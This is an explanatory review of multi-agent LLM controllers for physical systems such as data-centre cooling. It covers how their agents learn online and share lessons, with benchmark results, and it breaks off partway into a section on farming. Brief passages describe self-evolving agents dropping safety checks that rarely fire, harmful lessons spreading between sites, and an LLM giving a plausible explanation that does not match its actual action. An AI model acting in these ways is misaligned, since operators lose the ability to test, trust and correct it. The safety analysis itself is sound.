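# Real-time learning and strategy sharing in multi-agent LLM controllers: benefits and safety risks for physical systems

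## What is a multi-agent LLM controller, and what would it mean for it to learn while running?

A multi-agent LLM controller is a team of software agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), that together choose the control actions for one physical system. The system might be the cooling loop of a data centre, the heating of an office block, a farm's irrigation or part of a power network. Automatic control of such systems long predates LLMs and still relies mostly on fixed rules and numerical optimisation. So far, LLMs have been used for it mainly in simulators. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and found four with evidence from a pilot and none that reported sustained operation.

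Most LLM controllers also stay as their designers left them. An agent may learn on Monday that a certain pump responds slowly, then start again on Tuesday with no record of it. Researchers are building other LLM agent systems that keep such discoveries and pass them from one agent to another. Doing the same in a controller could save energy and prevent some repeated mistakes, but the controller running the pumps next month would then differ from the one engineers tested. Weighing the benefits against that risk requires some idea of what parts such a controller has and which of them can change.

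### The plant, the setpoint and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, even when it is an office or a field. A setpoint is the target value that a controller gives to the equipment, such as 21 °C on a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room temperature, compares it with the setpoint and switches the heating on or off. This affects the room temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. This cycle of measurement and action is a feedback loop.

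A fixed rule can run such a loop on complicated equipment. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen et al., 2025) describes one for the liquid that cools a supercomputer's servers, adapted from a guideline of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Every two to five minutes, the rule gives each cabinet of servers a score from 0 to 3, where 3 means the cabinet has been above its critical temperature for two minutes. If all the scores are 0, the rule raises the coolant's temperature setpoint by 0.1 °C, which saves energy. If the scores add up to 2 or more, it lowers the setpoint by 0.3 °C times the total, so one cabinet scoring 3, with the rest at 0, lowers it by 0.9 °C. The setpoint always stays between 18 and 30 °C. The controller responds to new readings but doesn't learn from them, so the same readings and starting setpoint will produce the same action next year.

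An LLM can replace the rule. *ThermoLLM* (2026) tests this on a simulated building with five zones. Every 15 minutes, the model receives the temperature, humidity and occupancy of each zone, along with the weather, the power draw and its own previous action. It returns ten numbers, a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The design limits heating setpoints to between 12 and 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints to between 23.25 and 30 °C.

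An LLM agent, more generally, is a language model that runs in a loop in which it observes, decides, acts through tools and sees the result. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put the deciding step into a formula:

a ~ π(a | I, o, m)

The agent draws its action a from a probability distribution π, given a standing instruction I, the current observation o and any material m that the software has retrieved from the agent's memory. The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, determine π for any given inputs. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. If an agent acts differently today because of what happened yesterday, then either m contains something new, or the weights, the instruction or the tools have changed.

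Because the agent samples its actions from a distribution, its behaviour can also vary for reasons unrelated to experience. Neubauer and colleagues mention a multi-agent workflow for optimising buildings whose recommendations varied from one run to the next. Such variation is not learning, though it makes the controller harder to test.

A multi-agent controller consists of several agents with different roles. Such systems existed long before language models. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical kind, such as a formation of drones, as a closed loop of perception, communication, decision and control, usually based on an explicit mathematical model. Agents built on language models exchange text instead of bare numbers, and their designers assign them roles much as a manager would. Wang and colleagues see these agents as an addition to the classical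 kind, which they still consider essential for reliable low-level control. Language models differ in how directly they control equipment. *From Detection to Action* (2026) covers both ends of the range, from a team of agents that read sensors and adjusted actuators in an industrial temperature task to an LLM that sat above a production line's existing automation and issued schedules.

### Two designs for data centres

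Two designs that researchers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) published in 2025 show what such a team can look like. One, LC-Opt, uses a digital twin, or detailed simulation, of the liquid cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Liquid absorbs heat from the servers and transfers it to a hot-water loop through one of 25 cooling distribution units. Cooling towers then release the heat to the outside air. A controller can set the temperature and flow of the liquid, the opening of the valve that feeds each group of servers, and the temperature of the water leaving the towers. In one example from the paper, three groups of servers were at 44.6, 41.3 and 42.7 °C. The trained controller supplied coolant at 28.4 °C and 27.9 kilograms per second, and split it 32, 35 and 33 per cent between the three.

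In the agent team that Naug and colleagues propose for this plant, a Sensor agent collects and cleans the readings, a Control agent chooses the action, and the Sensor agent passes that action to the actuators. A Maintenance agent looks for anomalies in the equipment and predicts failures. An Agent Monitor tracks the other agents' performance and recommends improvements. A Configuration agent manages control parameters and the settings of the LLM agents, and an Orchestration agent handles messages and exceptions. The design's documentation, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agentic LLM-Based Digital Twin for Liquid Cooling*, sorts the components into LLM-supported agents for reasoning and planning, ordinary software agents for monitoring and interfacing, and tools for calculation and display.

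The other design controls cooling less directly. *DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025) simulates a group of data centres in different parts of the world, and its controller decides where and when each computing job should run. This is still control of a physical plant, because practically all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so running a job in Chile instead of Singapore moves heat from one cooling system to another. Six agents share the work: Sensor, Analyst, Planner, Validator, Executor and Monitor.

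Both papers mainly present simulators that other researchers can use as benchmarks to compare controllers. Their performance figures come from control policies trained by trial and error and from LLMs fine-tuned to imitate those policies. Neither paper reports how a full agent team performs over months, so the teams are best read as designs that have only been demonstrated.

### One 15-minute cycle

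DCcluster-Opt advances in steps of 15 minutes. Guillen-Perez and colleagues chose this length partly because data on electricity prices and grid carbon emissions arrive every 15 minutes or every hour, and partly because chillers and cooling towers take minutes to respond. Shorter steps would take more computing time and add little. *DCoPilot* (2026), a controller for data-centre cooling, also makes one decision every 15 minutes.

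Suppose it is 14:00 and the group has five sites, as in the paper's experiments: California, Germany, Chile, Singapore and Australia. The simulator gathers new jobs and those the controller put off earlier. Each waiting job comes with 34 numbers. Four encode the time, five describe the job, and the other 25 give each site's free processors, graphics chips and memory, its electricity price and the carbon intensity of its grid. The Sensor agent turns these numbers into a labelled text record. The Analyst reads the record together with feedback from the previous cycle and writes a directive in plain language. In the paper's example, the directive names one site as the best place to concentrate work because its electricity is low in carbon and its temperatures are favourable.

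The Planner converts the directive into one decision per job, where 0 defers the job and a number from 1 to 5 sends it to that site. The Validator checks these decisions for nonexistent site numbers, formatting errors and violations of operating rules. Guillen-Perez and colleagues describe all six agents as LLM-based, so the Validator may make mistakes that a fixed program with hard limits would not. The Executor submits the approved plan.

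The plant then responds. Jobs sent to another continent spend time in transit and add transmission costs and emissions. Each site runs the jobs in its queue, the servers warm the air, and the cooling equipment removes the heat. In one configuration, a small neural network at each site also adjusts the temperature of the cooling air. Each cycle, it lowers the setpoint by 1 °C, raises it by 1 °C or leaves it unchanged, and the software keeps the setpoint between 18 and 27 °C. The simulator combines quantities such as energy cost, emissions and missed deadlines into a single score and moves the clock to 14:15. The Monitor agent logs the figures and writes a short assessment, which the Analyst will read at the start of the next cycle.

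That assessment carries experience forward by 15 minutes. Whether this counts as learning depends on what else, if anything, the system retains.

### The update rule and five depths of learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write learning by an agent as an update rule:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the parts of the agent that can change, namely its language model, memory, tools and workflow. The symbol τ is the record of what the agent observed and did during a task, and r is the feedback, which may come from the environment or from the agent's own criticism. The function f uses all three to produce the updated parts, θ′. Applying f after every task produces a series of versions of the agent, each built from the one before. For a cooling controller, τ would be an afternoon's log of temperatures and valve positions, and r might be the energy consumed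 and the minutes that servers spent too hot. Designers look for an f that maximises total utility over many tasks, and Shao and colleagues note that utility typically means task performance. Anything the designer leaves out of the utility measure, such as wear on a pump, does not guide the update.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule but adds that parts of f may themselves belong to θ, in which case the agent can change the way it learns. There is little dispute about the list of parts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) gives the same four, and *EvoDS* (2026) treats prompts, the agent's written instructions, as a separate part that can change while the weights stay the same.

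A hypothetical incident can show how differently these parts retain experience. A cooling tower cools water by evaporating some of it, but cannot bring the water below the wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines the heat and humidity of the outside air. The fixed rule in LC-Opt assumes that a tower gets within 2.8 °C of this limit at best. In the hypothetical incident, an LLM controller without such a rule sets a target of 26 °C for the tower water on a muggy afternoon, when the wet-bulb temperature is 25 °C. The fans run at full speed, but the water stays at about 28 °C.

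The mildest response is reflection within the run. The agent sees that the water has not cooled, notes this in its working text, and raises the setpoint for the rest of the afternoon. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) calls this "intra-test-time" adaptation, in contrast to "inter-test-time" learning, which happens between tasks and draws on accumulated experience. The note is lost when the run ends, so the agent makes the same mistake on the next muggy day.

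An agent can store a lesson from experience in memory and reuse it after the run ends, for instance "at a wet-bulb temperature of 25 °C, do not set the tower water below 28 °C". *Evo-Memory* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents on long streams of tasks, describes a cycle in which the agent retrieves relevant entries, uses them to act and then updates the store. Luo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of entry, from least to most refined: the raw log of the afternoon, a critique of that log, and a general rule drawn from many afternoons. (They call the critique "reflection", but unlike the note above, it stays in memory.) The general rule is the most useful and also the easiest to get wrong. "Tower water cannot go below 28 °C" fits the muggy afternoon, but on a cool, dry day it would leave the servers warmer than they need to be.

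The agent might go further and write a tool, such as a short program that reads the weather data and returns the lowest temperature the tower can reach. Lin and colleagues distinguish memory, which is text that influences the model's reasoning, from tools, which are code that the system executes. A written procedure for starting a second tower is therefore memory, while a program that starts the tower is a tool. The difference matters in a plant because code acts the same way every time, even when the humidity sensor fails. Lin and colleagues also point out that a tool tends to stay in the library once it has proved useful, even if it is dangerous.

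Experience can also change how the agents divide the work. After a few bad afternoons, the system might start having the Maintenance agent review every tower setpoint first, or it might drop a checking step that rarely finds anything. Shao and colleagues describe AFlow, a program that searches through possible workflows written as code, guided by the results of running them. If such a search scores workflows only on energy and speed, it will tend to remove checks that rarely find a problem, whatever their purpose.

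Finally, the system can fine-tune the model on its logs, so that the Control agent no longer needs a note to stop it from proposing 26 °C on muggy days. The gains can be large but limited to one type of equipment. Neubauer and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised an LLM's accuracy in diagnosing faults from 29.5% to nearly 100% on a benchmark for air-handling units. The gain carried over to other air-handling units, but chillers and other classes of equipment needed separate fine-tuning.

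| What changes | What persists | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes within one run | Nothing after the run ends | The agents in that run, and anyone who reads the log | End the run |
| Lessons in memory | Text: rules, worked cases, critiques | The agent that owns the memory, or every agent with access if it is shared; also people | Delete or edit the entry |
| Tools and procedures | Code or written steps in a library | Every agent with access to the library; also engineers | Remove the item, then find whatever depends on it |
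| Division of work | Roles, their order and the links between agents | Engineers and the orchestrating software; every agent feels the effect | Restore an earlier version of the workflow |
| Model weights | Billions of altered numbers | Nobody directly; every agent on that model acts on them | Reload an earlier copy, which also discards everything learned since |

An operator who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore them in minutes, but can't remove one bad lesson about cooling towers while keeping forty good ones about pumps, because the weights don't store them separately. Lin and colleagues' claim that weight changes are impossible to roll back precisely is therefore right about individual lessons but too strong for the weights as a whole. They describe changes to text as reversible, and deleting a single lesson from a text memory is easy at first. But if the bad lesson stays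 in force for a month, it shapes that month's actions, and the logs of those actions may lead to further lessons that don't mention the tower. Deleting the original entry leaves those lessons in place, and no deletion can repair a pump that ran too hard in the meantime.

The column on who can read the change also needs some caution, because LLM controllers can explain themselves in fluent prose, which may give the impression that their weights are readable. In LC-Opt, Naug and colleagues gave an LLM the readings and the chosen action and had it explain the action. A human expert found that one explanation accounted for the raised coolant temperature but not for how the liquid was divided between the three branches. The LLM had written a plausible account afterwards, without inspecting the numbers that produced the action.

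Lin and colleagues call a system "self-evolving" only if it meets three conditions: some signal of success or failure guides its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent itself decides when and what to change. An agent that appends every interaction to a memory file does not qualify because nothing guides what it stores, and neither does a system in which people approve each step. Online learning is a broader term for any lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by its own experience in operation. A cooling controller whose lessons take effect only after an engineer approves them therefore learns online, but is not self-evolving by Lin and colleagues' definition. The broader term is more useful for a physical plant because the controller's behaviour can drift away from what the original tests covered even if an engineer approves each change.

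### Where the HPE designs sit

Both HPE designs change an LLM's weights before deployment. The researchers first use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, to train a policy (a mapping from readings to actions) that performs well in the simulator. They then distil this policy into a language model by recording what the policy does in many situations, converting the records to text and fine-tuning the LLM to give the same answers.

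Naug and colleagues choose the training examples with some care. For each recorded situation s they compute the weight

l(s) = log π\*(a\*|s) − min log π\*(a|s)

This is the gap between the log-probability the trained policy π\* gives its preferred action a\* and the lowest log-probability it gives any action. A large gap means that the choice of action matters, as when heat from one group of servers rises suddenly, and the LLM sees such situations more often in training. In terms of the update rule, f runs many times on simulated experience and then stops. In the paper's plan for real plants, training also ends before the policy is installed. After testing on a physical rig and a period in which the software only logs its proposals, engineers would install the policy as a lightweight program optimised for inference (producing actions from an already trained model).

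Neither design learns online through its weights. DCcluster-Opt comes close to learning while running with the Monitor's summary, which Guillen-Perez and colleagues present as a means of "reflection and adaptation". Strictly, this is reflection within a run, because the Monitor writes for the next cycle and they describe no store of lessons that would survive a restart. But a cooling plant's controller may go for months without a restart, whereas a software agent that fixes a bug finishes and starts afresh. If each summary influences the Analyst's next directive, and that directive influences the next summary, a mistaken belief about one site could persist for weeks. Guillen-Perez and colleagues do not test this, and a 30-day simulation like the one they use for their other controllers would be a reasonable place to start.

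LC-Opt's Configuration agent manages control parameters and the settings of the other LLM agents, and its Agent Monitor recommends how to improve them. If the system applied those recommendations on its own, it would be learning through lasting changes to how the agents divide the work, without storing new lessons in memory or updating any weights. The paper's experiments compare control policies and grade explanations, but they do not test these two agents retuning the team over time, so the effect is unknown.

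### Learning online, sharing lessons and coordinating actions

An agent team can learn online, share lessons or coordinate actions without doing the other two, though discussions often conflate the three.

Coordination means that agents fit their current actions together. The six agents of DCcluster-Opt coordinate every 15 minutes and could do so for years without learning anything. The means of coordination can look much like a shared memory. *Carbon-Aware RL-LLM Control for Energy-Efficient Liquid-Cooled HPC Data Centers* describes a related HPE design, tested on the digital twin of Frontier, that connects eight specialised agents through a common backbone for data and messages. A lesson differs from a message in that it stays in use for longer. The message "Tower 2 is at 28 °C", posted at 14:00, is out of date by 14:15, whereas the lesson "Tower 2 responds slowly below 10 °C", if kept,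 will affect decisions next winter.

Online learning and sharing can each happen without the other. The agent that controls the towers might build up a private memory of their quirks while the agent that controls the cabinets stays unchanged. Agents could share lessons without learning online if an engineer collected the lessons from one site, checked them, and loaded them as read-only text into the agents at another. In LC-Opt, a single trained policy can serve many similar cabinets at once, so all of them are controlled by the same strategy from the start without exchanging anything.

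How far learning can be separated from sharing depends on whether the system learns by updating model weights or by writing text memories. If several agents run on the same model, a weight update changes all of them at once, so the lesson spreads before anyone can check whether it suits them all. A text memory starts with the agent that had the experience and reaches the others only when something moves it into a shared memory, a store that several agents can read. This move, called promotion, may happen automatically, depend on a score or a vote, or wait for a person to decide. At that point, the lesson about the muggy afternoon can still be compared with the conditions at the other sites.

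## How can agents share what they learn, and how much does sharing help?

Promotion is one step on the path from the log of one agent's work to another agent's prompt. Four systems from 2026 cover the whole path. ShareMem (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, 2026) lets assistants that serve different people reuse each other's procedures. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects agents that work in separate simulated environments. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents built on different software frameworks exchange experience. In *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a large cloud model advises small models that run on local servers.

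The researchers tested all four in software, on recorded web pages, text simulations of household chores, planning puzzles, coding and question answering. None of the systems has run a pump or a cooling tower, so the lesson that illustrates the path below is invented.

### From one agent's log to another's prompt

Suppose an LLM controller runs a data centre in a desert. On a 35 °C afternoon with 15% relative humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 18 °C. The controller sets the cooling tower water to 21 °C, the towers reach it, and the servers stay cool.

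The software logs the run. MemCo stores the log as a graph that links each observation to an action, each action to its feedback, and the feedback to the next observation. CoMIC splits the log at each subgoal. The log's contents limit what a lesson can include. If the log has the air temperature but not the humidity, no later step can recover the humidity.

A language model then extracts the lesson, here "on afternoons of about 35 °C, set the tower water to 21 °C". XferAgent turns a successful run into a strategy and a failed run into a warning. How general the lesson is affects how well it transfers to other tasks. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing up the same coding runs in four formats, from a raw log of commands to a short general insight, and giving them to agents working on other kinds of coding task. Without memory, GPT-5-mini averaged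 52.3% over six benchmarks. Raw logs raised the average to 53.4% but lowered the score on two of the six, while insights raised the average to 56.0%.

Next, the software strips local details. MemCo replaces particular objects with roles and keeps the conditions under which the lesson applies, so the procedure "fill, then heat" can be shared while the kettle's location stays private. ShareMem also tells its language model to replace personal values with an instruction to look them up in the receiving user's own memory. If the software removed only the names of the site and its towers, the cooling lesson would still contain 35 °C and 21 °C. ShareMem's approach would change the lesson to something like "work out the lowest temperature your towers can reach this afternoon and set the target there".

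The promotion rule decides whether the lesson leaves its owner. In MemCo, the software counts the runs that support a lesson (n⁺) and those that contradict it (n⁻). It then computes a cautious estimate of the success rate, the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval:

W = [n⁺ + z²/2 − z√(n⁺n⁻/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), where n = n⁺ + n⁻ and z = 1.645

Lessons with W of at least 0.35 enter shared memory if they also pass a filter for incomplete records. When no run contradicts the lesson, W is n⁺/(n⁺ + 2.71), or 0.27 after one supporting run and 0.43 after two. Two successes and one failure give 0.25, which is too low. W reflects how often a lesson worked but not how varied the conditions were, so two successful afternoons at the same desert site would be enough. In tests, using this rule instead of the raw success rate cut the shared memory from 736 lessons to 426 and raised accuracy by 2.27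 points in familiar settings and 1.43 in unfamiliar ones.

CoMIC decides which lessons to admit using the cloud model's confidence in its own assessment, scored from 0 to 1. It subtracts 0.1 if the log is very short and another 0.1 if the model needed a second attempt. The threshold is 0.75 for lessons from weak agents and 0.60 for lessons from strong agents. XferAgent has no admission threshold and sorts lessons when it retrieves them. Promotion would be a natural point for an independent check on lessons before they spread.

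A new lesson may overlap or conflict with one already in shared memory. Suppose a coastal site contributes "on afternoons of about 35 °C, set the tower water to 31 °C". MemCo combines the evidence for two lessons only when their conditions, actions and outcomes match exactly, so it would keep both rules. XferAgent compares numerical representations of the texts. If exactly one stored lesson of the same type is similar enough, it merges the two; if several are, it merges only when one is clearly the closest match. Two sentences that differ in a single number can look very similar to XferAgent, so a merge might hide the disagreement. In ShareMem, a language model edits the shared collection and could combine the two rules into one that mentions humidity, or replace one with the other. It also decides separately what to do with local and shared copies, so a lesson that the desert site later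 deletes can stay in the shared pool.

The software at the receiving site retrieves a few lessons for the current task. ShareMem retrieves up to five, counting local and shared lessons together, and chooses lessons from the same website first. With Qwen 3.6-27B, this raised the proportion of same-website lessons from 59% to 95% but improved the score by only about a point. A second model scored no better with it. MemCo discards lessons whose conditions contradict the current state. When Liao and colleagues pasted in five local and five shared lessons without this selection, accuracy fell by 10.7 points in familiar settings and 16.1 points in unfamiliar ones.

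XferAgent also weighs a lesson's record at other sites against its record at the receiving one:

score = (successes here + κ × success rate elsewhere) / (uses here + κ)

With κ = 2, the value used in the household-chore tests, a lesson that succeeds 90% of the time elsewhere starts at a new site with an estimated success rate of 0.90. The estimate drops to 0.45 after two failures there and to 0.30 after four. Local results change the estimate fairly quickly, but in a cooling plant each of those failures would mean an afternoon of inadequate cooling.

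Finally, the agent reads the lessons in its prompt and acts. It can still ignore them. In CoMIC, the latest observation takes priority over the guidance when the two conflict.

### The desert lesson on the coast

At the coastal site the air is also 35 °C, but at 55% humidity the wet-bulb temperature is about 28 °C. A search for lessons about 35 °C afternoons finds the desert rule, and the controller sets the tower water to 21 °C. Naug and colleagues assume in LC-Opt that a tower can cool water only to within 2.8 °C of the wet-bulb temperature, which here means about 31 °C. The fans run at full speed all afternoon, and the water stays about 10 °C above the target. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so going from 80% to full speed nearly doubles it for very little extra cooling.

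Overheated servers may be a bigger problem than the wasted electricity. Frontier's heat, between 8 and 28 megawatts according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), leaves through three liquid loops in series. Heat flows only from a warmer loop to a cooler one, so if the tower water is 10 °C warmer than planned, the loops before it and the servers have to run warmer too. If the controller has accepted extra computing jobs planning for 21 °C water, the servers may exceed their temperature limit before it can move the work elsewhere.

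This is negative transfer, the harm done when one agent applies a lesson that was right for another agent in different conditions. The desert controller reported accurately, and data from more desert afternoons would only have strengthened the case for promoting its lesson. The lesson should have included the wet-bulb temperature, either as a condition for using it or as the quantity from which each site calculates its own target.

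Kim and colleagues found similar failures among coding agents and traced them to three main causes. Some agents followed a memory that resembled the new task only on the surface. One, for example, tried to write files in a C++ project with a routine meant for R. Others passed a superficial check suggested by a memory and took that as proof that their work was correct. Others applied a generally good practice where the task called for something else. Having a language model choose the most useful memories or rewrite them for the new task did not solve the problem. On three benchmarks, these methods averaged 59.8% and 60.8% respectively, against 63.0% for plain similarity search.

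### Messages, pools, clouds and weights

The simplest way to share a lesson is for one agent to send it to another. This suits a small team inside one plant but scales poorly. If the controllers of Frontier's 25 cooling distribution units all messaged one another, they would need 300 two-way links. An agent added later would also miss all earlier messages unless each of the other agents had kept a copy.

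A single shared pool avoids this, and it need not be large. Kim and colleagues' pool of 431 memories had a higher average score on three benchmarks than AgentKB, which had 5,899. Memories written by one model also helped another, though each model did best, or tied for best, with its own. The weakness of a pool is that it mixes local facts with general ones unless something separates them.

MemCo and ShareMem therefore give each agent a local memory alongside the shared one. Liao and colleagues tested the two memories separately and together on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with Qwen3-32B. In unfamiliar room layouts, agents completed 89.6% of tasks with only local memory, 97.1% with only shared memory, and 97.9% with both. In familiar layouts, they completed 96.1% with only shared memory and 97.4% with both. Shared memory accounted for most of the gain in unfamiliar layouts,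 and adding local memory to it helped slightly in both settings.

In cloud-to-edge distribution, one powerful model extracts lessons for the small agents. In CoMIC, the small agents upload their logs and continue without waiting for a reply. When only small agents took part, a response took 69 seconds on average, which would fit easily into a data-centre scheduler's 15-minute cycle but would be too slow for a control loop that must respond within seconds. Every site gets its guidance from the same model, so that model's errors, and any harmful lessons it lets through, can reach all of them.

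Agents can also share what they learn without exchanging any text. In *Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), each agent fine-tunes an adapter, a small add-on to the language model's weights, on its own successful runs. Over 20 rounds, a server averages the adapters and sends the result back to every agent, while the logs stay with their owners. With Llama-2-Chat-7B on five simulated tasks, including a maze, an online shop and a word game, the average success rate was 66%, compared with 53% for agents that trained alone on fixed examples and 56% when the adapters from that same kind of training were averaged. Only the full system also learned from new runs, so the three-point gain from 53% to 56% is a better estimate of what sharing alone contributed. In the online shop, plain averaging lowered success from 68% to 61%. When Chen and colleagues let failed runs into the training data, the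 full system's average fell to 40.5%.

Fed-SE starts every agent from the same averaged weights in each round, even if one agent is at a desert site and another is at a coastal site. *FedWorld* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with a shared model of the environment that preserves each participant's local rules.

### What the four studies measured

The fairest test of sharing compares an agent that has only its own memory with one that can also draw on other agents' lessons. Each of the four studies includes some version of this comparison.

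| System | Test and model | Own memory only | With sharing | Memory during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareMem | Steps on web pages, Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1% | 47.2% | Frozen |
| ShareMem | Personal service tasks, Qwen 3.6-27B | 26.9% | 29.1% | Updated after each fully successful task |
| MemCo | Chores in unfamiliar layouts, Qwen3-32B | 89.6% | 97.9% | Frozen |
| XferAgent | General assistant questions, GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.8% | 52.2% | Frozen |
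| CoMIC | Share of subgoals completed in five games and puzzles, Mistral-7b | 12.4% | 16.0% (weak agents only); 17.8% (one stronger agent added) | Started empty and filled during the runs |

In a frozen-memory test, researchers fill the memory beforehand and don't change it while they score the agent. The test shows how useful a finished collection of lessons is to an agent that did not write all of it. It provides little evidence about live operation, where agents keep adding lessons and act on lessons that earlier ones helped produce.

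Hu and colleagues ran ShareMem with four models on three benchmarks. On Mind2Web, where an agent picks the next action on a recorded web page, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points compared with using only each user's own memory. Memory grew during the test only on VitaBench 2.0, a stream of delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 simulated users, where the gains were 1.3 to 2.5 points. On MemoryCode, which tests whether an agent remembers a user's coding rules, the gains were 0.2 to 2.9 points. Having many shared lessons probably contributed little to the MemoryCode gains, since the shared pool for one of the three subsets ended up with a single entry.

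That pool was small because ShareMem consolidates lessons twice, first within each user's memory and then, using only the accepted changes, in the shared one. When Hu and colleagues wrote to the shared pool directly from raw sessions, the pools held 67 to 82 entries instead of 1 to 40, and scores were lower in all three subsets. Two-stage writing also used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in total. Adding every new lesson without consolidation produced pools of more than 460 entries, many of them near-duplicates.

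MemCo had the largest gains. Liao and colleagues compared it with four other memory systems and an agent without lasting memory. In unfamiliar ALFWorld layouts, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 82.8% of tasks with MemCo, 57.7% with the best rival and 46.3% without memory. Qwen3-32B completed 97.5% with MemCo, 87.2% with the best rival and 79.7% without memory. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, MemCo raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 13.8% to 30.5%, while the best rival reached 21.7%. MemCo did less well with GPT-4o-mini, roughly tying with the best rival on unfamiliar layouts (50.0% against 49.3%) and scoring slightly lower than the agent without memory on planning puzzles (55.6% against 57.8%).

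Li and colleagues also tested XferAgent with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on GAIA, a harder benchmark of 301 questions that require web searches, documents and tools. The model answered 48.2% correctly without memory and 52.2% with XferAgent, a difference of 12 questions. The five other memory systems all lowered its score, to between 41.9% and 47.5%. XferAgent's local memory alone also lowered the score, while its shared memory alone raised it to 50.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that local experience contributed more than shared experience, but their figures suggest the opposite, because removing shared experience lowered XferAgent's score by 5.3 points and removing local experience lowered it by only 1.3.

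Gains elsewhere were small. On ALFWorld, XferAgent completed 88.7% of 274 tasks, compared with 84.7% without memory. The best alternatives completed 88.3%, one task fewer than XferAgent. Chance may account for some of these differences. In a separate check on 45 questions, accuracy fell by 11 points when Li and colleagues changed a setting that turned out not to affect which lessons the agent received.

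Li and colleagues also let agents on two frameworks, SmolAgents and OWL, contribute to one shared memory, then tested a single SmolAgents agent on 60 new questions. Its accuracy, averaged over three levels of difficulty, rose from 40.4% with two contributors to 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each contributor added experience from 20 questions, so the improvement may come from the extra experience rather than the mix of frameworks.

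CoMIC helped agents that could barely do the tasks. Its small model, Mistral-7b, completed 3.0% of tasks working alone with its own memory, 6.5% with guidance that the cloud model had distilled from other weak agents, and 7.5% after a GPT-4 Turbo agent joined. But almost all the improvement came from Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with only ten instances, where the share of completed subgoals rose from 6.7% to 32.2%. On the other four tasks together, sharing among weak agents lowered that share from 13.8% to 11.9%, and adding the stronger agent only brought it back to 13.9%. The guidance for the weak agents came mostly from failed runs.

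### When sharing helps and when it hurts

Sharing helps most when the receiving agent has little relevant experience. Hu and colleagues showed this by keeping the Mind2Web tasks the same and changing which user had which experience. When no user had prior experience of the website, sharing raised step success by 4.1 points. When users had such experience for about half the tasks, the gain was 1.3 points, and when they had it for 99%, sharing made no difference (−0.1). A newly opened data centre would be like the first case, and one that has run through several summers would probably be like the last.

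The quality of the source matters at least as much. In the standard test, lessons came from correct human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with the agents' own attempts, mistakes included, ShareMem's score fell from 46.6% to 40.7%, while the score of agents that used only their own memory fell from 41.9% to 40.4%. The advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. This is important for a controller in operation because it would learn mainly from its own attempts.

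In another test, the agents started with empty memories and learned as they went, which is closer to live operation. ShareMem scored between 37.8% and 39.0%, depending on how strictly the software selected runs to learn from. Agents with only their own memory scored between 34.7% and 37.3%, and agents without any memory had scored 36.9% in the main test. Strict selection kept out bad lessons but left few runs to learn from, with about 34 qualifying at the strictest setting and 192 at the loosest. Selection would be harder in a plant. In the test, the software could check each step against the recorded correct action, but a cooling controller has no such record, and the full effect of a bad setpoint may appear only hours later.

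Li and colleagues ran XferAgent three times over the same 165 GAIA questions and updated its memory after each answer. The share of questions solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 67.9% and then 74.6%. Some of that rise would happen without learning, because the agent had three tries and the comparison agent without memory had only one. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a component that learns during deployment. After each task, it updates a table that governs when the agent retrieves, tidies or deletes memories. With GPT-4.1-mini, average success over six benchmarks was 2.6 to 4.2 points higher than with a fixed retrieval method, and the agent read 11 to 24% less text. But the component learns how to use memory within one system, and does not pass lessons between sites.

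Sharing can also do harm when one user's facts reach another. Hu and colleagues tested a version of ShareMem that showed agents other people's preferences, clearly labelled as such. Agents sometimes used these preferences even though they were told not to let them override the current user's. Among failed tasks in which other people's preferences were visible, the researchers confirmed such mix-ups in about 3.4% of cases, and in 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B on coding tasks. The equivalent in a plant would be using a pump's speed limit or a tower's lowest reachable temperature from a different site. ShareMem's normal design prevents these mix-ups by letting agents share procedures but giving each one access only to its own user's preferences.

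## How well have LLM agents adapted in physical systems so far?

The measured gains from shared memory came from web tasks, games and question answering. There is less evidence from heaters, buildings and farm fields, and most of it comes from simulators. Researchers have mainly tested a more modest ability, which is whether LLM agents can cope with a season, price pattern or fault they weren't trained on. It is still largely unknown whether the agents get better at running a physical system by learning from experience.

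### Wheat in two climates

The clearest test of adaptation is a farming simulation in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), in which a team of LLM agents managed a wheat field for 241 days with no person approving its actions. Each day the team could do nothing or apply one dose of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water. Farming is a hard test because the team cannot remove fertiliser once it is in the soil, and the harvest comes only at the end.

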